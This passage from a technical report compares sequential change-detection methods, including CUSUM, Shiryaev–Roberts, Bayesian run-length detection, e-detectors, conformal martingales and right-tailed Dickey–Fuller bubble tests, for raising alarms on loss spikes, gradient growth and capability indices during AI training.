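CUSUM therefore raises fewer false alarms than Shewhart's rule and detects the shift four times as fast. Raising the Shewhart threshold to match CUSUM's average run length would increase the Shewhart delay to about 52. But the comparison depends on the size of the shift. The next table uses the same two rules, with CUSUM still subtracting 0.5 from each value.

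| Actual shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart, threshold 3 | CUSUM, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average run length) | 741 | 931 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The simple rule is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. The K2 Team's test for loss spikes is a Shewhart rule, which suits sudden jumps but would be poor at detecting a loss that had settled slightly too high. A monitor can run both rules on the same metric, but their false alarms add up, so each rule needs a somewhat higher threshold than it would alone.

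### Which rule is best

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point, so "best" needs a definition. Gary Lorden proposed one in 1971, and Moshe Pollak proposed another in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985). Both definitions apply only to rules whose average run length meets a required minimum. Let ν be the number of normal values before the change, and T the position of the value that sets off the alarm.

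- Lorden's criterion is the largest value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν] over all change points and all possible histories, where the plus sign counts a false alarm as zero delay.
- Pollak's criterion is the largest value of E[T − ν | T > ν] over all change points.

Lorden's criterion measures the detection delay for the worst change time and the worst normal values before it. Pollak's also uses the worst change time, but averages over the normal values that have not already caused a false alarm. The two are equal for CUSUM because the worst earlier values can only bring S down to 0, its starting value, so the worst delay is the delay for a change at the first value.

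Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any required average run length. In the worked example, therefore, no rule with an average run length of at least 931 can have a worst-case delay below 10.4. Any other algorithm, including a neural network, would need additional data or more frequent false alarms to do better.

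Finding an optimal procedure under Pollak's criterion has proved harder. Pollak suggested starting the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic from a random value, chosen so that the expected delay is the same for every change point. *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) gives an example in which a well-chosen fixed starting value is optimal instead. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) describes the general problem as still unsolved. The remaining gap matters little in practice. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's influence on the field, cites a proof that the difference between a suitable fixed start and the optimum shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer.

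The ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which starts from 0, is exactly optimal in a different setting, where engineers restart the detector after every false alarm and the real change comes only after many false alarms. It then has the shortest average delay of any rule with the required average run length. A monitor on a pretraining run that lasts for weeks fits this setting reasonably well.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates how much the choice of rule matters. The figures below are for an average run length of about 1,000, with each rule tuned to the shift being detected.

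| Shift | Worst-case delay, CUSUM | Worst-case delay, Shiryaev–Roberts | Delay after many false alarms, CUSUM | Delay after many false alarms, Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 10.25 | 11.14 | 9.79 | 9.64 |

For a shift of 1, the rules differ by less than one observation, so an engineer can choose whichever is more convenient. For a shift of 0.1 the difference is large enough to matter, and it favours CUSUM in the worst case by much more than it favours Shiryaev–Roberts in the other. (The 10.25 is slightly low. The standard tables imply about 10.5 at the same threshold, and the discrepancy probably comes from the numerical method.)

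The first row also shows that the 60-observation delay in the simulation by Xie and colleagues was short by luck. They used CUSUM with almost the same threshold, which gives an average delay of over 200 observations.

Researchers do not all agree on which criterion suits real monitoring. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's because they find Lorden's overly pessimistic. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) traces the difference to what determines when the change happens. Pollak's criterion fits a change whose timing is unrelated to the data, such as a cable breaking, while Lorden's fits one whose timing may depend on the values observed so far. Training instability looks more like the second kind, because a large gradient recorded in the log can itself push the weights into a bad region. Lorden's pessimism therefore seems more reasonable here than for a broken cable.

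### Why fewer false alarms cost so little

Delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. The first-order law for the best detectors is

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / (KL divergence per observation)

Suppose the alarm threshold is h on the logarithmic scale. Healthy data starting from a given point produce evidence of that strength with probability at most e^(−h), so false alarms are at least about e^h observations apart on average. After the change, evidence accumulates at the rate of the KL divergence, D, so reaching the threshold takes about h/D observations. Lorden and later Tze Leung Lai proved that no rule can do better in the limit of very rare false alarms.

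In the worked example, the law gives a delay of ln(940)/0.5, or 13.7, but the true delay is about 10.4. The law is too high because a threshold of 5 guarantees an average run length of only e⁵, or 148, and the actual average is about six times that. The gap stays nearly constant as the threshold rises, so the law predicts differences in delay well. Raising the average run length from 1,000 to 10,000 should add ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6, observations to the delay, and the calculations by Moustakides and colleagues show an increase from 10.25 to 14.83. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found the same constant gap for data in which each value depends on the one before.

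For small shifts, the law can be badly wrong at ordinary false-alarm rates. With a shift of 0.1 and an average run length of 1,000, it predicts a delay of 1,382, but the true worst-case delay is 243. The law is suitable for planning only when the average run length is much longer than the predicted delay.

Where the law applies, a small increase in delay makes false alarms much rarer. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 10 increases the average run length from about 940 steps to about 141,000, by Siegmund's formula, and the delay from about 10 steps to 20. On a metric that arrives every ten seconds, false alarms would come every 16 days on average instead of every two and a half hours, and detecting a real shift would take less than two minutes longer. A Shewhart rule with the same average run length would take about 2,400 steps to detect the shift, or nearly seven hours.

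For a capability index with a new record every ten weeks, even a threshold of 5 means a delay of about two years. Lowering it to 2 reduces the average delay to 4.5 records, or about ten months, but also reduces the average run length before a false alarm to 39 records, or about seven years. An analyst who would respond to an alarm by checking the scores may well find that rate acceptable.

### An average run length of 940 is not 940 safe steps

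A monitor with an average run length of 940 has about a 63 per cent chance of giving a false alarm within its first 940 steps. With Shewhart's rule, every healthy step carries the same small chance of a false alarm, regardless of what came before, so the time until the first one follows a geometric distribution. Its continuous version is the exponential distribution, for which the chance of an alarm by time t is

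1 − e^(−t / average run length)

When t equals the average run length, this is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. A minority of very long waits raises the average well above the typical wait.

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts carry evidence from one step to the next, so the formula is only approximate for them. In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) proved that, for a broad class of statistics including Shiryaev–Roberts, the waiting time approaches an exponential distribution as the threshold rises. The approximation is already good at ordinary settings. SigmaXL, a statistical software company, simulated CUSUM with the average run length set at 370.4. Half of the false alarms came within 255 observations, compared with 257 under the exponential formula.

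For the detector with an average run length of 940, the chance of a false alarm is about 10 per cent within 100 steps and 50 per cent within 650. An engineer who wants to avoid false alarms should therefore choose the threshold to suit the length of the training run. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 10 per cent over the 450,000 steps of K2-Horizon's flagship, the average run length has to be about 4.3 million. By Siegmund's formula, this requires a CUSUM threshold of 13.4, which gives a delay of 27 steps for a shift of 1. Under ideal conditions, one detector could monitor the whole run with little risk of a false alarm and still react within five minutes.

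An average run length alone guarantees very little about early false alarms. For example, a rule could ignore the data and raise an alarm at the first value half the time and at value 1,879 otherwise, and its average run length would also be 940. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies which rules exclude this behaviour and proves that, for a class of statistics called e-detectors with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within t steps is at most t/b.

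The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R has this property. On healthy data the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so R rises by 1 per step on average. If the detector stops at the alarm or at step t, whichever comes first, the expected value of R at that point is at most t. R is at least the threshold b whenever there has been an alarm, so its expected value is also at least b times the chance of an alarm by step t. That chance is therefore at most t/b, and the proof needs no approximation. With a threshold of 940, the probability of a false alarm in the first 94 steps is at most 10 per cent.

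### What training data do to these guarantees

The proof of CUSUM's optimality assumes that the values are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are each known and fixed. Training metrics violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations delay detection, while others make the false-alarm rate meaningless.

A wrong guess about the size of the change mainly slows detection. A CUSUM tuned for a shift of 1 takes 38 observations to detect a shift of 0.5, while one tuned for 0.5 takes about 31. Runaway growth also keeps increasing after it begins, rather than jumping once to a new level. CUSUM still detects it, usually sooner than a fixed shift of the same initial size, but the theorem that CUSUM is the fastest rule no longer applies.

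Heavy tails are a more serious problem. Loss spikes on the K2-Horizon flagship were far more common than they would be under normally distributed noise. Each value x adds x − 0.5 to S, so a single value of 5.5 is enough to take S from 0 to its threshold of 5. This increment counts an extreme value as overwhelming evidence of a lasting shift. If healthy data sometimes contain such values, they are weak evidence of a shift, and the correct likelihood ratio may be close to 1. One remedy is to limit how much any single value can add to S, but this slows the response to a genuine large jump.

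False alarms are also more common when successive values are dependent, because several high values in a row are then not unusual. This applies to loss and gradient norm, which both depend on weights that change only slightly at each step. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky add that with dependent data the waiting time until a false alarm may no longer be close to exponential, in which case even a correct average run length is a poor guide to the risk over the next hour.

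The detector is most sensitive to mistakes in the baseline. With a threshold of 5, the average run length of CUSUM falls from 931 to 142 if the healthy mean is 0.25 instead of 0, and to 38 if it is 0.5. Learning alone can produce an error of that size during a training run, because it moves the mean of nearly every metric that engineers watch.

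## Sequential alarms when the baseline or growth rate is unknown

CUSUM requires the healthy mean and the size of the shift, which an engineer often doesn't know. The engineer may be tempted to use an ordinary significance test instead, checking after each new value whether the average of all the data so far differs from the expected level, at the usual 5 per cent error rate, and raising an alarm at the first significant result.

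The 5 per cent applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. If the engineer looks five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. It rises to about 19 per cent with ten looks and 37 per cent with 100. The increase is fairly slow because successive tests share most of their data. If each look used a fresh batch, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, for five looks and 40 per cent for ten. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for software that monitors deployed AI systems, gives this formula.

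With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain in both cases. For accumulating data, the test compares the running total of the noise with 1.96√n. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that this total keeps returning to values near √(2n ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. Every detector with a finite average run length also gives a false alarm eventually, but the engineer knows how often to expect one.

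### Searching over every start and size

The generalised likelihood ratio tries every possible start of the change and, for each start, the shift size that fits the data best. Suppose for now that healthy values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a shift of size θ began m values ago, and those m values add up to s, the evidence for it is

θs − mθ²/2

This is largest when θ equals the average, s/m, where it is s²/(2m). The detector calculates s²/(2m) for every possible start and raises an alarm when the largest result passes a threshold.

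The eight values in the CUSUM example were 0.9, −0.8, 1.4, 0.6, 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and 2.4. The evidence is highest for a shift starting at the third value, which was in fact the first shifted one. The last six values add up to 8.4, so the evidence is 8.4²/12, or 5.9, and the estimated shift is their average, 1.4. CUSUM reached only 5.4 because it assumed a shift of 1. But the generalised ratio is also at least as high as CUSUM's total on healthy data, so it needs a higher threshold for the same average run length.

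If the healthy mean is also unknown, the detector can estimate it from the values before each candidate start. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) simulates this for noise in which each value depends on earlier ones, with a change halfway through 10,000 observations. When the training period was shorter than the 5,000 healthy observations, the version that estimated the mean as it went along did much better than the version that treated the mean as known, because more healthy data gave it a better baseline.

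The search takes memory and computing time that grow at least in proportion to the length of the series, because every new value adds a candidate start (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). Engineers can limit the search to a recent window, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which they don't know. The software package *gridcp* (2026) instead checks a spaced grid of starts, so memory and computing time grow only with the logarithm of the series length. If the candidates were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps back, a run of 450,000 steps would need 19 of them.

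### Averaging over growth rates

A mixture averages the likelihood ratios for several possible changes instead of picking the largest. On healthy data, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so their average does too, but the largest has an expected value above 1. Shin and colleagues warn that replacing the average with a maximum does not in general preserve the false-alarm guarantee.

In the invented series from the first section, a metric exceeded its baseline of 10 by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Suppose the engineer doesn't know in advance whether an excess that starts at 1 will stay constant, grow by half at each step or double at each step, and gives each possibility a weight of one third. The table shows the natural logarithm of the evidence, counting from the true start.

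| Assumed growth of the excess | After 1 value | After 2 values | After 3 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 50 per cent each time | 0.5 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 per cent each time | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 0.5 | 2.3 | 9.6 |

After three values, the mixture's log-likelihood ratio is only 0.9 below that of the correct guess. The gap can never exceed ln 3, or 1.1, because the mixture always includes a third of the best likelihood ratio. With 100 equally weighted growth rates, the gap would be at most ln 100, or 4.6. Closing it would take about nine observations of a steady shift of one standard deviation, and far fewer if the excess keeps doubling. Not knowing the growth rate therefore delays the alarm fairly little, as long as the list includes a rate close to the true one.

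Growth makes the computation harder. With a constant shift, the evidence from each new value doesn't depend on when the shift began, so the one-line updates of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts still work, run once for each shift size. With a growing excess, the evidence depends on how long ago the growth began, so the detector needs a separate total for each combination of start time and growth rate. Restricting the start times to a grid would probably keep the computation manageable.

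### Bayesian detection and its prior

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change point. (This is a different quantity from the average run length before a false alarm.) The user chooses λ, the expected number of observations between change points, and a model of the data within a run. Each new value triggers the same update:

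1. For each run length r, calculate how probable the new value is, given the values already in that run.
2. Multiply the result by the current probability of r and by 1 − 1/λ. This is the weight for the run continuing, with length r + 1.
3. Multiply by 1/λ instead of 1 − 1/λ, and add up the results over all r. This is the weight for a run length of 0.
4. Divide every weight by their total, so that they become probabilities.

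In step 3, the new value counts as the last one of the old run, so the probability of a run length of exactly 0 is always 1/λ, however extreme that value is. Evidence of a change appears over the next few values, as short runs become more probable. An alarm rule should therefore use the total probability of short runs, for example those under ten values.

The result depends heavily on λ. In the simplest case, with a single change between two known distributions, the odds that the change has happened are roughly R/λ, where R is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. On the eight values above, R ended at 571. With λ = 250, the probability of a change is about 70 per cent. With λ = 100,000, the same data give 0.6 per cent, and reaching 70 per cent would take about 12 more observations on average. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as a setting for the detector's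 sensitivity, which increases as λ decreases.

An engineer could estimate λ for loss spikes from past runs. The first phase of the K2-Horizon flagship, for example, had about one spike per 2,500 steps. There is almost no data for estimating λ for accelerations in AI progress, since Epoch AI's index has only one dated example.

Adams and MacKay tried their method on measurements from drilling a well, three years of stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters, with λ set to 250, 250 and 1,000. The detected changes matched visible jumps and known events, but Adams and MacKay did not measure false alarms or delays, or try other values of λ. Each update takes more computation as the series grows, unless the software drops very improbable run lengths. The method also assumes that values within a run are independent draws from one distribution, so it can mistake the steady effect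 of learning for a series of small changes.

### Betting against the baseline

Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee however often someone checks the data. One way to build them is as a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new value, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. Call the wealth W. If W is never negative, and its expected next value is never above its current value while the data are healthy, Ville's inequality holds:

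P(W ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

The proof is the same as for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, except that the expected wealth stays at or below 1 instead of rising by 1 per step, because no betting strategy can make a profit on average in a fair game. With δ = 0.01, the wealth has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 if the data are healthy.

One bet needs only the baseline median. It multiplies wealth by 1.5 when a value exceeds the median and by 0.5 otherwise. On healthy data the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. Starting from a wealth of 1, eleven exceedances in a row raise it to 86, and a twelfth raises it to 130, past the threshold of 100. If healthy values are independent, the chance that twelve in a row all exceed the median is 1 in 4,096.

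The bet doesn't assume that values are normally distributed, and heavy tails can't cause a false alarm, because a huge value counts the same as one just above the median. Ignoring size also slows detection, so a loss that jumps from 0.9 to 18 takes twelve steps to set off the alarm, although a person reading the log would notice it after one. After a shift of one standard deviation, 84 per cent of values exceed the old median, and wealth takes about 20 steps to reach 100.

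Smaller changes may never set off the alarm, because wealth tends to shrink if fewer than about 63 per cent of values exceed the median. Smaller stakes would increase wealth in that case, but they would take longer to detect a big change. GLIDE therefore averages wealth over many stake sizes. This is the mixture idea again, and Ville's inequality still holds.

Betting does not remove the problem of dependent data, either. Its guarantee requires that the chance of exceeding the median be at most one half given all earlier values. This fails if, for example, healthy values stay on the same side of the median from one value to the next 80 per cent of the time. Any twelve consecutive values would then all be above the median about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent if they were independent.

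### Restarting the bet

A bet loses most of its power if it starts long before the change. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so after 100 healthy values, half of them above the median, wealth is about 0.0000006. The alarm then needs 47 exceedances in a row instead of 12, and after 1,000 healthy values it needs 367. GLIDE reports a similar problem with its own monitor, which averages over the whole history, so a long stable period delays the alarm. Its documentation suggests averaging over recent batches only.

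Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every observation and letting all the earlier bets continue. They call the combined wealth an e-detector. If M is the total wealth of all the bets and f is the factor for the new value, the update is

M ← (M + 1) × f

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts update with a betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio. Taking the richest single bet instead of the total gives a version of CUSUM:

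M ← max(M, 1) × f

Earlier losses can no longer delay the alarm. Even if M is almost 0 when the change begins, nine exceedances in a row bring the total to 112. The richest-bet version needs at most twelve. These counts are the same whether the change follows 100 healthy values or a million.

The guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because each new bet adds another chance of a lucky streak. With a threshold of b, the average run length is at least b. For the median bet with a threshold of 100, it is between 100 and about 150. This is because the expected total at the alarm equals the alarm's expected time, and a single step can't raise the total much above 150. Ramdas also showed that the chance of a false alarm within t steps is at most t/b. Limiting that chance to 10 per cent over 450,000 steps requires a threshold of 4.5 million, which the total reaches after 36 exceedances in a row, or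 six minutes at ten seconds per step.

The guarantee requires no large archive of healthy data and no simulation to set the threshold. In an example using basketball scores, Shin and colleagues treated the Cleveland Cavaliers as unchanged while the team's expected points margin was −1 or lower, and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. An engineer could set up a gradient-norm monitor the same way by clipping the logged value at a fixed maximum and specifying the highest average that still counts as healthy.

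Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, obtain a stricter guarantee by giving later bets smaller starting amounts, so that all the stakes add up to no more than 1. The chance of ever giving a false alarm is then at most δ, as with a single bet. But with one of their schedules, a bet placed at step 100,000 starts with about one 27-millionth of a unit, and it needs about 34 more observations to make up for that when the shift is one standard deviation. The stricter guarantee doesn't seem worth this delay if someone will restart the monitor after a false alarm anyway.

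Saha and Ramdas also drop the requirement to state which distributions count as healthy. Their detector calculates the evidence against every candidate baseline and uses the smallest result, so it raises an alarm only if no single baseline fits the whole series. It still needs healthy data to compare against, because if runaway growth began at the first observation with a jump to a new constant level, it would look identical to a healthy run at that level.

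### Conformal martingales

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replace the known baseline with the assumption that the series is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of its values is equally probable. Independent values from any single distribution are exchangeable.

The detector gives each value a strangeness score, which could be the value itself. Let p be the share of all values so far that are at least as strange as the newest, with ties broken at random. If the series is exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each p is independent of the earlier ones. A gambler can then bet on small values of p, for example by multiplying wealth by 1/(2√p), which averages 1.

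Suppose the metric produces 99 healthy values and then starts to grow, so that each new value is the highest yet. Each p is then at most 0.01 and each factor is at least 5, so a bet placed just before the growth starts is worth more than 100 after three values. The method suits runaway growth unusually well because each new value ranks above all the earlier ones. After a single jump to a constant level, the new values are soon ranked against each other as well, and their p-values become less extreme.

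A loss that falls because the model is learning is not exchangeable. A bet on unusually low values would soon win, and the alarm would be correct but useless because it only detects learning. A bet on unusually high values can miss a real jump. If the loss started near 12 and has fallen to 0.9, a jump to 2 ranks below thousands of early values and looks ordinary.

Shin and colleagues note that conformal methods fit into their framework, so the same restarting method gives an average run length of at least b. They add that choosing the strangeness score may be difficult. For training metrics, the score would first have to remove the effect of learning, which requires some model of how learning normally changes the metric.

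### A frozen checkpoint as the baseline

In *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020), Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen trained neural networks on a sequence of image-classification tasks without giving the software the times when the task changed. To keep learning from affecting the scores, they kept a copy of the weights from 100 steps earlier and used it to score the batches that arrived afterwards, instead of monitoring the current network's loss. The copy doesn't learn, so its scores should vary only by chance while the task stays the same.

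They then applied a generalised likelihood ratio to each window of 100 scores, allowing both the mean and the spread to change. For every possible split with at least 25 scores on each side, the software calculated

100 ln(V) − n₁ ln(V₁) − n₂ ln(V₂)

Here V is the variance of the whole window, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of its two parts, which contain n₁ and n₂ scores. The largest result had to exceed a threshold found from 100 million simulations.

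To account for repeated testing, Titsias and colleagues limited the total probability of a false alarm between real changes to 1 in 10,000. The first window after a detection was allowed 1 per cent of that total, and each later window was allowed 99 per cent of the previous window's share, so the sum could never exceed the limit. This works if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, which was closer to true for larger batches. The drawback is that the threshold keeps rising during a long period without a detection.

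The table compares their method with a version of Adams and MacKay's. The score is the number of correct detections divided by the number of changes that were either true or claimed, so 1 is perfect. A detection counted as correct if the estimated date was within five steps of the true date. For the Bayesian method, the table gives the best result from four alarm thresholds.

| Task sequence | Checkpoint, batches of 10 | Bayesian, batches of 10 | Checkpoint, batches of 100 | Bayesian, batches of 100 |
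|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits with scrambled pixels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, five new classes at a time | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits, one new class at a time | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, one new class at a time | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The checkpoint method has a clear lead on small, noisy batches, but most of the lead disappears with batches of 100. The comparison also changes both the detector and the scores, because the Bayesian detector used scores from the network that was still learning instead of frozen scores. The frozen scores may account for much of the difference, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the detector's.

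The score measures how accurately a method dates a change and mostly doesn't reflect how late the alarm comes. The checkpoint method tests every 50 steps and needs 25 scores after the change, so its alarms come between 25 and about 75 steps late. That delay is fine for noticing a new task but would be far too long in a training run where the gradient norm doubles every five steps. All the changes in these experiments were abrupt, at least 500 steps apart, and caused by the data rather than by instability in the network.

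### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons use a fairer measure, the average delay at a matched average run length. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) applies it to kernel methods, which compare recent data points with older ones by similarity and can therefore respond to changes other than a shift in the mean. In 200 simulated series per setting, most methods detected moderate or large mean shifts in under about ten observations. One method, MMDEW, often failed to detect the change within 1,000 observations. The paper counted each such failure as a delay of 1,000, so MMDEW's true average delay was longer than reported.

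*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that chooses its bets as it goes along. To keep the game fair, it chooses each bet before the next observation arrives, by estimating when a change might have begun and training a classifier to separate the data before and after that point. The bet's payoff depends on how strongly the classifier assigns the new observation to the later group, compared with its average output on a separate set of healthy examples.

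These adaptive bets detected changes faster than conformal martingales with a fixed score, at the same nominal average run length, in two sets of text. In one, a set of restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The other consisted of clinical notes drafted by an AI system before and after a software update. The adaptive bets were also mostly faster on photographs of birds, though a fixed score designed for yellow bills matched some of them when the change involved yellow bills.

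Surprisingly, a fixed score for ambience was slow to detect the change in the restaurant reviews. The engineers had guessed the right change but described it badly. Someone monitoring dozens of training metrics without knowing which will move first has the same difficulty, so adaptive bets look promising there. But Zhou and colleagues tested data that AI systems receive and produce, and they assume that observations are independent, which is not true of training metrics.

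Zhou and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee also holds only in the limit of a large healthy set, but their experiments used 30 examples. An average of 30 values is typically off by 0.18 standard deviations, and a baseline error only slightly larger makes CUSUM's false alarms far more frequent. They still found that false alarms stayed at or below the intended rate, perhaps because their thresholds are conservative.

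### Choosing a method

For a single training metric with a defensible upper limit on its healthy average, an e-detector with a mixture of stakes is probably the best default, because its guarantee requires the least knowledge of the noise. If the engineer has many healthy runs to simulate from, a generalised likelihood ratio or a mixture of growth curves will usually detect growth sooner. Bayesian detection is most useful when the engineer wants a probability to act on and has a real basis for choosing λ. The table lists the computation needed for each new value.

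| Method | What the user must supply | Guarantee | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 5 per cent tests | an expected level | none after the first look | very low | false alarm certain in the end |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | a noise model and a simulated threshold | average run length, if the noise model is right | grows with the series, unless a window or grid limits it | heavy tails or dependence cause false alarms; a short window misses slow growth |
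| Mixture of likelihood ratios | a healthy distribution and a list of growth rates | average run length of at least b | one total per shift size; more for growth curves | slow if the true growth is unlike anything on the list |
| Bayesian run lengths | λ and a model of the data within a run | probabilities that are right only if the prior and model are | grows with the series, unless the software drops improbable run lengths | a poor λ makes it jumpy or slow; drift looks like repeated changes |
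| Single bet | fair odds on healthy data | chance of ever giving a false alarm at most δ | very low | loses power during a long healthy period |
| E-detector | fair odds on healthy data | average run length of at least b; chance of a false alarm by step t at most t/b | very low for one stake size | dependence or a drifting baseline makes the odds unfair; cautious stakes delay the alarm |
| Restarted conformal martingale | a strangeness score | average run length of at least b, if healthy data are exchangeable | one ranking against past values | learning breaks exchangeability or hides a rise |
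| Frozen checkpoint with a likelihood ratio | a window length and a false-alarm budget | chance of a false alarm between changes within the budget, if scores are independent and follow a bell curve | an extra forward pass and stored weights | late by at least a quarter of the window; weak on small batches |

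## Tests built for explosive growth

Most of the detectors described so far compare new values with a healthy level, such as a mean or an upper limit. Economists who look for bubbles in share prices rarely have such a level, because they disagree about what a share should cost. Instead, they test whether a series rises faster the higher it gets. These tests were built for asset prices, and no published work appears to apply them to a training metric or a capability indicator.

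### One equation with three kinds of behaviour

The simplest model of a series that depends on its own past is

y(t) = a × y(t − 1) + noise

*Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2007) illustrates the effect of the coefficient a with three values. With a = 0.9, a shock loses half its effect in about seven steps, so the series keeps returning to its average. With a = 1, shocks never fade and the series is a random walk, which wanders without returning or accelerating. With a = 1.02, the series is explosive, meaning that every deviation grows by 2 per cent per step and doubles in 35 steps.

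To estimate a, the analyst subtracts y(t − 1) from both sides and adds a constant:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = c + b × y(t − 1) + noise, where b = a − 1

This is the Dickey–Fuller regression. A positive b means the series rises by more when it is already high. The test statistic is the estimate of b divided by its standard error. Most users look for very negative values, which are evidence that a is below 1, whereas the right-tailed test uses high values as evidence that a is above 1.

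The table shows the regression results for the invented series from the first section (10, 11, 9, 12, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18, 26), where growth begins at the sixth value.

| Data up to | Latest value | Estimate of a | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th value | 12 | −0.64 | −3.6 |
| 8th value | 14 | 0.08 | −1.4 |
| 9th value | 18 | 1.18 | 0.3 |
| 10th value | 26 | 1.78 | 2.5 |

The ninth statistic is near the edge of what a random walk this short might produce, and the tenth is well past it. The fixed threshold of 13 triggered an alarm earlier, on the eighth value, but setting it required knowing that healthy values average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The regression doesn't require either number, because adding 1,000 to every value or multiplying them all by 50 would leave its statistic unchanged.

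The alarm threshold, or critical value, is low because this regression tends to underestimate a on a random walk, which makes most of the statistics negative. In a long series, only 5 per cent of them exceed −0.08, while the equivalent threshold for a bell curve is 1.64. Analysts find critical values by simulating thousands of random walks and calculating the statistic for each. They usually also add several earlier changes in y to the regression to absorb short-term dependence between values.

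### Expanding and flexible windows

A single test on the whole record often misses temporary growth. Phillips and colleagues cite the economist George Evans, who showed in 1991 that a bubble that repeatedly grows and collapses can be mistaken for a series with *a* below 1, because each collapse resembles a return to the average.

Their remedy is to repeat the regression over an expanding window. The first regression uses the first 10 per cent of the data, and each later one adds the next observation. The supremum statistic is the highest test statistic from these regressions. Its critical value comes from applying the same procedure to simulated random walks.

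The expanding window always starts at the first observation, so an early boom and bust stays in the data and can hide a later one. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) therefore lets the starting point move as well. For each end point, the method runs the regression on every sufficiently long window that ends there and keeps the highest statistic. The highest of these values across all end points is the test statistic for the whole record. Using more windows makes it more likely that noise will produce a high value, so the critical value is higher.

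The analyst must also choose the shortest window to allow. Very short windows give wild estimates of a, while long ones can miss a brief episode. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, a review of the field, gives the rule that Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend. For a record of T observations, the minimum window is this share of the record:

0.01 + 1.8/√T

With 100 observations, the minimum window is a share of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 of the sample, or 19 observations. When the hundredth value arrives, the expanding test requires one new regression and the flexible test requires 82. Over the whole record, the expanding test requires 82 regressions and the flexible test 3,403.

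For the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining run of 450,000 steps, the rule gives a minimum window of about 5,700 steps, or 16 hours at ten seconds per step. A window that long would make the test much less sensitive. Suppose healthy values are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an excess starts at 1 and doubles at every step. In a window of 19 values, the estimate of a passes 1 when the excess reaches about 8. In a window of 5,700, the excess has to pass 128, because thousands of healthy values that keep returning to their average outweigh a few explosive ones. Applying the test only to the latest 100 or so values would work better.

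Both procedures can date an episode as the data arrive, which economists call date-stamping. The episode starts when the statistic for the latest end point first exceeds its critical value, and ends when the statistic falls back below it. The calculation uses no later data, so it works as an online detector.

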